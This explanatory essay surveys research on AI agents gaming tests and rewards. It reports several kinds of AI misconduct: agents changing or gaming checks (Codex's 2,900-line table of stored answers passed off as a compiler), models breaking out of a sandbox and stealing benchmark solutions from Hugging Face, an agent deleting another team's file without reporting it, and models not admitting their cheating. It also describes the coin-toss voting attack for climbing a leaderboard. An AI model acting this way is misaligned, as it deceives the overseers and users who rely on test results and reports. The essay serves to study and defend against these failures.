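A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests can influence an agent at two stages. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the test results become the reward, and training changes the model. Later, when the trained agent works on a job, its owner often gives it tests to pass. The agent runs them, reads the failures, edits the code and tries again. Only the code changes at this stage, but the agent is still searching for whatever passes the tests.

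If a coding agent can see the tests, the easiest way to pass them may be to write a program that stores the expected answers. Stored answers don't help with unfamiliar inputs, so hidden tests bring the effort of gaming the tests closer to the effort of writing software that works. The software's owner can also compare the visible and hidden test scores. If a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the agent may have focused on passing the tests instead of making the software work.

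### Single features and combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built around this comparison. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines of code. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and a visible suite that averages 59 tests, each checking one feature.

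The hidden suite averages 93 tests, which combine the features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The agent can read in the specification that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both suites, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" of a program as

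Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of that suite's tests that the program passes. A program that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which they paired with several other models. An outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions and selected which to develop further. Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods they tried.

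The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution's code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models, as measured by MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and in several settings widened it.

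The most blatant case came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program, AIDE, selected versions by their visible score, so it selected the table over the real compiler.

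The hidden suite exposed this trick immediately, but only to the researchers, since AIDE never used the hidden scores. If AIDE had chosen by hidden score, it would have picked the real compiler. Each choice would also have revealed a little about the hidden tests, which becomes a problem when a suite is reused for many rounds.

### Gaming or inability

Deliberate tricks like the table were rare. Far more often, the agent wrote features that worked individually but not in combination. One database it wrote had separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns existed. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as a moderate form of reward hacking, although they say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests.

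In a broad sense they are right, because the program passed the check without the substance. But the regress argument also requires that optimization found the difference between check and substance. An honest programmer who can't manage a large system would leave the same sort of gap, because programmers fix the failures they can see and leave the others in the code.

Even without gaming, ordinary mistakes can make the gap between visible and hidden test results grow with program size. Suppose each part of a program works 98% of the time, each visible test uses one part, and each hidden test needs ten parts to work together. If the errors are independent, the program passes 98% of the visible tests and about 82% of the hidden ones, a gap of 16 points. If each hidden test needs thirty parts, the hidden pass rate drops to about 55% and the gap grows to 43 points.

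One SpecBench experiment helps separate the explanations by making some combination tests visible to the agent while keeping the hidden suite the same. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been capable of building a more coherent system but had lacked the feedback to do it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, which SpecBench attributes to the difficulty of the work. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which looks more like a difference in ability than in gaming, because a stronger optimizer should be better at finding tricks and these models were mainly better at the job.

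How the hidden score changes as the visible score rises is more informative than the size of the gap between them. If both rise, working toward the visible tests is improving the software, even if the gap is large. In the compiler run, the visible score rose from 53% to 97% while the hidden score fell from 43% to zero. This is the kind of reversal described in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, and it is hard to attribute to inability because the agent had already written a better version.

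Someone can also read the program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching agents that gamed programming problems. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. So a large gap between visible and hidden test scores is a good reason not to use the software, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent wrote it.

### Training on leaky tests

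The agents in SpecBench had already finished their training, so the experiment can't show whether flawed tests teach a model to game them. Zhang (2026) tested this question in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained two versions of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems, using the original tests to reward one version and the extra tests to reward the other. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang then scored both versions on new problems, using the extra tests.

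The version with the better tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper bound on its advantage was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest difference to ignore.

The original tests were flawed and inflated the reward by about 8 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Some of the others failed only because of quirks in the test suites. Training therefore kept rewarding broken code, but the model didn't learn to produce more of it. False accepts reached their long-run level within the first few steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of a trick. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and false accepts didn't grow in either.

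Moya and colleagues' condition for harmful training explains why the damage was so small. If false accepts don't grow as a share of accepted responses, more reward means more correct programs, even when false accepts make up a large share. Flawed tests alone did not produce learned gaming in this experiment.

A plausible reason is that the mistakes had little in common. An error that gets past three tests on one problem earns a reward only on that problem. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, by contrast, a trick the model had seen before worked on every prompt. Zhang's result may not hold for large models trained for much longer, although a run twice as long also showed no growth.

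Getting models to game tests can be hard even when many exploits are available. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing gaming through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tended not to generalize gaming from one problem to another. When it trained models directly on examples of gaming, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the behavior much more readily.

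Zhang also found a way to locate weak tests that takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model before training it and looked for those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This predicted quite well which problems would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method needs a second, better test suite, which fits Moya and colleagues' proof that nobody can find false accepts from the old verifier's verdicts alone.

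### When the agent looks for the answers

Hiding a test doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Scale AI, a testing company, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. On another benchmark, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, agents searched the project's history for information about later versions of the code.

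In July 2026, some OpenAI models went much further while the company was measuring their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks, left its usual safeguards off and put them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models broke out of this environment and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took test solutions from its production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the benchmark.

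OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had removed much of what would normally hold them back, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would try something similar. It is relevant to hidden checks because their secrecy depends on computer security. Gaming a test is only as hard as the easiest route, and one route is to steal the answers. That route gets easier as agents get better at hacking, even if nobody changes the tests. An owner can store fewer finished solutions, but the tests have to exist somewhere before the agent finishes, unless the owner draws them at random afterwards.

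### When the agent recognizes a test

An agent may also know that it is being tested without knowing what the test contains. If it behaves better then, its test results will be misleading. For example, an agent that recognizes 90% of tests and behaves honestly in them, but games half of all other tasks, would game 5% of tests and 50% of real work.

Models seem to be recognizing evaluations more often. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. thezvi adds that the older model was already highly aware of them, sometimes without mentioning it.

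There is less evidence that agents behave better when they recognize a test. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents opportunities to cheat. Cheating was no less common in episodes where an agent voiced suspicion that someone was testing its honesty. This is some evidence against the idea that suspicion makes agents cheat less, but it covers only suspicions that the agents expressed. A clumsy trap might also make an agent both more suspicious and more likely to find the way to cheat.

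Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had attempted to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules.

### Do all agents aim at the check?

The argument so far assumes that the agent is looking for a way to pass the check. A critic of the regress argument can reject that assumption. Most human programmers wouldn't hand in a table of stored answers, even if they were sure to get away with it, because they are trying to write a compiler. If an AI agent is also trying to do the task, a blind spot in the check may do no harm. Whether optimization produces a program that passes without doing the task would then depend on the agent as well as the check.

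Training seems to affect how often models exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same tasks, with natural shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. Under identical checks, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

Later results show much larger differences. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose as reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte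 file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

CheatBench has ten categories, from mathematics to board games. Most of its tasks contain a planted clue that leads to something the agent shouldn't use. In one, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph using only what the picture shows, but the image data mentions a file with the coordinates. The agent can notice the mention, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them with its next command.

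The table compares CheatBench with the Gray Swan rates in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For two of the models, CheatBench includes only an earlier version.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 47% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 46% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
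| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

The benchmarks themselves, rather than a huge improvement in the model, probably account for most of the difference between the two versions of Astra in the first row. In the documentation that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment evaluations.

CheatBench records an attempt to cheat even if it fails, so its rate reflects how often agents try to cheat more than how often they fool a check. A cheating agent may still deliver working software, for example by copying an existing fix from a project's history. Whether the substance is missing then depends on what the user wanted. The copied fix is enough for someone who needs a repaired program, but not for an interviewer who wants to see the agent's own work.

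CheatBench also leaves most of its rules unstated. Phan and colleagues reason that an employer doesn't list every kind of fraud, and that an explicit ban would hint that the model is being tested and turn the task into one of following instructions. When they added a reminder such as "Don't cheat!", cheating often fell substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of the reminders. Cheating also varied with the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

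*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how the wording of instructions affected cheating by 22 models doing hacking exercises. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions included a detailed list of prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure, though four models cheated more under such instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles the regress on a small scale, since closing one route moved some agents to another, but total cheating still fell by about three quarters.

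A low average can also hide frequent cheating in one category. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest CheatBench score, 11.2%, and five of its ten category scores are zero. But it cheated 62% of the time in mathematical research, where the agent has to prove an open conjecture on its own and can open a planted archive with a claimed proof. That category accounts for more than half of its overall score.

### What a low rate is worth

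The low rates refute a strong version of the premise about optimization, which holds that any capable agent will exploit whatever difference it can reach. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models, and it almost always left the shortcuts alone in Gray Swan's scenarios. But capability is still relevant. On matched CheatBench tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than several newer models did, and used fewer of those they found.

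An agent with a low rate of exploiting shortcuts may still exploit them under other conditions. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. Thaman found that some models with rates near zero went back to exploiting shortcuts when the tasks got harder, as one would expect if they had behaved well partly because the honest work was easy.

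Even a real gaming rate of 0.8% can matter when an agent has many opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities "many times a day in ordinary work". If the opportunities are independent, an agent with that rate has about a 55% probability of gaming at least one out of 100.

The problem is worse if someone asks for a hundred versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score on the visible tests. A single version that games those tests can win, as the table of stored answers did in the compiler task. The selection creates the optimization pressure, so the winner can be a gamed version even if the agent almost never tries to game the tests.

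The obvious way to get an agent that aims at the substance is to reward honesty in training, but that reward is another check. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic had to roll back, partly because its agents had learned to game an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. So the reply moves some of the burden from checking each program to checking the agent's dispositions. This may still be worthwhile, because a developer can examine one agent far more thoroughly than its users could examine each of the many jobs it does.

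## Machine-learning competitions: what repeated use does to a hidden test set

If someone picks among an agent's attempts by their scores on hidden tests, each choice reveals a little about the tests. Machine-learning competitions are a good place to measure how fast this information accumulates, because entrants can submit many attempts and see a score for each, but never see the test answers.

On Kaggle, the most widely used competition site, the organizer publishes a training set of examples with the right answers, or labels, and a test set without labels. Entrants submit a guess for every test example. Kaggle immediately scores each submission on one part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It keeps scores on the rest secret until the end, when it uses them to pick the winners.

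The organizer wants a model that predicts new cases of the same kind. A test score is good evidence that a model does this only if the submission doesn't depend on the test labels. Submissions start to depend on the labels once entrants use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. Adaptive overfitting is the resulting gap between the score on a reused test set and the accuracy on fresh data.

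### Climbing a leaderboard with coin tosses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how to climb a leaderboard without looking at the data. A slight variant works like this for yes/no labels:

1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing coins, and submit them all.
2. Keep each sheet that scores above one half, and flip every answer on each sheet that scores below.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the sheets now give.

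Suppose there are 10,000 hidden labels and the entrant submits 1,000 random sheets. Each sheet gets about 5,000 answers right, with a standard deviation of 50, so its score differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average. Flipping every answer on the sheets that scored below 5,000 raises the average score to about 5,040, which means each sheet is right about a given label 50.4% of the time. Of the 1,000 votes on that label, about 504 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the 500 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

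In general, with n labels, flipping gives each sheet an average edge of about 0.40/√n over one half. The k votes on a label then contain about 0.40k/√n more right answers than k/2, with a standard deviation of √k/2, so the lead is 0.80√(k/n) standard deviations. The normal curve has a height of about 0.40 at its center, and for a small lead the accuracy of the majority is therefore roughly

1/2 + 0.40 × 0.80√(k/n) ≈ 1/2 + 0.32√(k/n).

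This approximation holds when k is well below n. An entrant could also learn the labels one at a time, by changing a single answer and watching the score. But after 1,000 submissions they would know only 1,000 labels and have to guess the other 9,000, for an accuracy of 55%. Voting does better because every submission gives a little information about every label.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets, which lowers the 60% to about 57%. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for a simulated leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse, because the attack tolerates errors of up to about 1/√n for n labels, or 0.016 for 4,000. Kaggle rounded to 0.00001, which is too fine to help.

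Only the last submission, the majority sheet, causes the problem. If an entrant fixes 1,000 submissions in advance, then by a standard bound there is a 95% probability that all of their scores on 10,000 labels are within 2.3 percentage points of their true accuracy. This bound applies to the coin-toss sheets but not to the majority sheet, which depends on the coin-toss sheets' scores and whose own score is wrong by 10 points.

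### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's fix, the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.05 it can announce only about twenty new scores, however many submissions arrive. A short message could describe everything an entrant learns, which limits how closely a submission can fit the hidden labels.

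The error of the announced best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so the Ladder can in principle handle exponentially many. But the constants are large enough that for 10,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the bound is about 16 points at 95% confidence, too loose to rule out the 10-point gain from voting. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random sheets. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so random sheets set only about log k records and the entrant has few useful votes to combine.

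*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness and reduced the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout for an analyst who can study a training set freely but can reach a second, hidden set (the holdout) only through a program. The analyst asks about some quantity, such as a model's accuracy. If its values on the two sets are close, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the result held up. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden value with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a set number of these noisy values. The program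 also adds noise to the threshold, so that no answer depends much on any single hidden example.

Their experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them, and tested the resulting model on the same hidden set. With an ordinary holdout, the measured accuracy was over 63%. The reusable holdout's estimate was correct to within its tolerance of about four points, though the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires.

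*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) had already shown that such methods have a limit. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method that must answer every question can stay accurate for more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches what adding noise can achieve. In both proofs, an analyst uses the answers to work out which examples are in the hidden set, then asks a question on which those examples are unrepresentative.

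With constants and logarithms left out, and for a fixed accuracy, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What it answers | Adaptive questions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Every question | Fewer than n |
| Scores with noise | Every question | About n² |
| Ladder | The best score so far | Exponentially many in n |
| Reusable holdout | Whether a training result holds up | Exponentially many, if fewer than about n² fail |

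The Ladder and the reusable holdout get past the n² limit by revealing less about the test set. The limit also applies to a very unusual opponent, who knows the whole population from which the organizer drew the examples and designs questions to find out which examples were drawn.

These results are a partial answer to the regress argument. They cover one kind of false accept, a submission that fits the hidden sample but not the population it was drawn from. For that kind, a designer can calculate how many times a test set can be queried before its scores become unreliable. The results don't help if the labels are wrong or the population isn't the one that matters.

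### Years of reuse with little damage

Researchers had used some test sets for years without any of these protections, so a lot of overfitting seemed likely. To look for it, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled images, by closely following the original procedures. They then ran existing models on the new sets (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

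When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old test images, the later improvements should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The old scores therefore overstated how well the models would do on other images, but apparently not because the test sets had been reused.

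Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison, because it normally splits each test set at random into public and private parts, which should be equally hard. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within two percentage points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had problems such as a non-random split, a test set of about 100 examples, or about 4,000 examples that came from only seven people.

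The speech recognition challenge received 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public test examples, more than seven submissions per example. Yet its top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private examples than on the public ones. In another popular competition, the top submissions did about a point worse on the private examples. Roelofs and colleagues also found more small gaps between public and private scores than chance would explain, especially among top submissions, so they don't rule out mild overfitting. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

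People may do so much less damage than the theory allows for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Competitors also tend to build similar models that make the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions may be equivalent to far fewer distinct ones. Many tasks have more than two possible labels, which makes a lucky guess rarer and voting less effective.

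Incentives probably matter too. Kaggle awards prizes on the private scores, so an entrant who inflates a public score gains only a temporary place on the public leaderboard. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence about people who are trying to build a better model, but weak evidence about people who would profit from the public score itself.

### Language-model leaderboards

Companies profit from a high place on a public leaderboard of language models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few preferred companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Tests on the real site also showed gains, even when the versions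 were identical.

Repeated submissions can inflate a score without any clever attack. If someone picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions, its score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, because that version was the luckiest. Kaggle's final scoring on fresh data would correct the error, but a leaderboard that keeps displaying the selected score doesn't.

When a test's answers are public, a developer can cheat without feedback. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately made a cheating version of GPT-2, a small, old model. It scored 92.86 on a translation test where the best model on the official leaderboard scored 26.20.

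Modern leaderboards also give richer feedback than the Ladder assumes, often reporting separate results for many tasks. Readers weight the tasks differently, so many submissions can be best under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can eliminate the Ladder's advantage. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches about log k, the size has to grow with √k, as it would if the organizer had to answer every question.

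They then attacked copies of four real benchmarks. They first submitted routers that randomly sent each question to one of two language models, then combined these routers by majority vote into a final one. When the leaderboard revealed an overall score only if it set a new record, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, making it a false winner, in 48.5% of trials on average. When the leaderboard instead showed task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average rose to 95.2%. On the HELM Lite benchmark, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

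The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than a developer would openly make. Allouah and Duchi do not say how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

Ordinary tuning still seems fairly harmless. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared using a separate validation set with using the test set to choose among 30 random settings. Using the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark that they report in most detail, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed if everyone tuned on the test set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harmful over-selection in about 60% of automated searches. However, 30 random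 settings is a small search, and nobody in these experiments was trying to exploit the test.

### AI agents as entrants

AI agents can try many more ideas than a person, but in ordinary research they haven't overfitted much either. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets, sometimes over several hundred rounds. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set, and those scores closely followed the scores on another set that the agents never knew about. The results were no worse when the agents received a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", instead of the scores.

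The researchers' explanation is that good strategies are short. They had another model summarize each strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave the summary to a fresh agent without access to the validation set. The fresh agent roughly matched or beat the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A summary that short can't contain the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

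The result changed when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score "at all costs". For several tasks they also made memorizing easier, for example by using smaller validation sets. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents with short summaries couldn't reproduce these gains. Using this failure to flag gaming caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. The check is promising for this kind of gaming, but none of the agents knew about it or had any reason to evade it.

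*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a 2026 study that also put agents under pressure by having a simulated user repeatedly ask for a higher score on a public file that included the labels. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs in which an agent raised the score by a shortcut, mostly by copying the labels or training on them. Agents took shortcuts earlier under more pressure, and stronger models took them more often. Explicitly telling agents not to use the labels mostly stopped this.

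A long search can make validation scores less reliable even when the agent has no access to the labels. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be luck, since picking by test score also favors submissions that happen to suit the test set. *AIRA_2* attributes the gain partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores.

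### A hidden check as a training reward

Reinforcement learning uses a check much more heavily than any competitor does. A run with 1,000 steps and 500 scored responses per step produces 500,000 verdicts. Each verdict also tends to reveal more than a leaderboard score does. If the reward shows whether a yes/no answer is right, one attempt reveals the label. A pass or fail on a suite of software tests reveals less, but the same problems may come up repeatedly.

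Training even resembles the voting attack, because it gradually raises the probability of well-scored responses and lowers that of others, much as the attack keeps some answer sheets, flips others and counts the votes. Neither the developer nor the model has to intend this. The factors that seem to protect human competitors, such as reacting only to large improvements, don't apply to a program that adjusts the model after every batch.

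A model that learns the hidden answers to its training problems doesn't necessarily do worse on new ones, and Zhang's leaky tests did little harm. A flaw that many problems share is a greater danger, because half a million verdicts give training many chances to find and reinforce it.

A developer can measure this damage with a second hidden set that never enters the reward, much like SpecBench's hidden suites. But if the developer uses that set to choose between versions or to decide when to stop training, it is being reused too. With 10,000 examples and a few dozen such decisions, the risk is probably closer to the risk seen in Kaggle competitions than to the worst case. The Kaggle record is much less reassuring if the developer automates those decisions and makes thousands of them.

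The Ladder would make a poor reward because it would return the same number for almost every response, and training relies on differences in reward between responses. Adding noise to the scores slows the leak of information about the hidden test, but training can average the noise out over many attempts. Fresh tests avoid the problem but take work to write, unless a program can generate them easily by drawing some part of the test at random after the agent has committed to an answer.

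## Model judges and grading panels: whether several different checks help

A program can generate fresh tests only for tasks where it can work out the right answer. No program can do that for a question like "What should I do about my chest pain?", so developers may have a language model grade the answers instead. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance". The grading model checks the answer against each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so an answer that meets criteria worth 7 points out of 10 earns 0.7.

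The grader can be wrong about any criterion. How much it helps to ask several different graders depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

### What another check adds

Suppose an answer has to pass three checks, and each check misses 10% of gamed answers. If the checks err independently, only 0.1% of gamed answers get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But an agent that tries 10,000 gamed answers should still get about ten through.

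Now suppose that 1% of gamed answers fool every check, perhaps because all the graders trust a confident citation of a study that doesn't exist. Each check still misses 10% overall, and its other errors are independent. Out of 10,000 gamed answers, these would get through:

| Checks an answer must pass | Fully independent errors | Shared 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 182 |
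| 3 | 10 | 107 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 |

A second check helps a lot whether or not the checks share a blind spot, but if they do, adding more checks never brings the total below 100. More diverse checks share a smaller blind spot, but any remaining correlation between them limits how low the total can go, and search can exploit the errors they all miss. Training then rewards the answers that got through and makes similar ones more common, so the rate can rise above the initial 1%.

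Requiring an answer to pass every check also means rejecting more good answers. If each of three checks independently rejects 10% of good answers, only about 73% of good answers pass all three.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much the errors of real models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

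Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert the overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between judges, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If further judges were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

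Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous sentences, where the human majority isn't clearly right. But on the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes. The judges' errors overlapped this much even though nobody was trying to fool them.

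### Searching a panel for its shared errors

Researchers had met the same limit in 2023 with ensembles of reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and an ensemble combines the scores of several. Thomas Coste and three co-authors reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles reduce the damage from optimizing too hard against a reward model's scores.

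In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar performance on ordinary data could give very different rewards once a language model was optimizing against them. Combining several in an ensemble therefore helps, because a trick that earns a high reward from one may not earn it from the others. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in the final tuning. Some kinds of gaming still worked because all the members made similar errors.

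Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as a formula. Write each judge's error as c + u, where c is the part that all judges share and u is the judge's own. If these parts are independent, the average score of J judges has an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges reduces the error particular to each judge but not the error they all share. Disagreement between judges reveals only the first kind, so a panel that disagrees widely can still be accurate on average, and perfect agreement can mean that an answer has fooled every judge.

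Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same.

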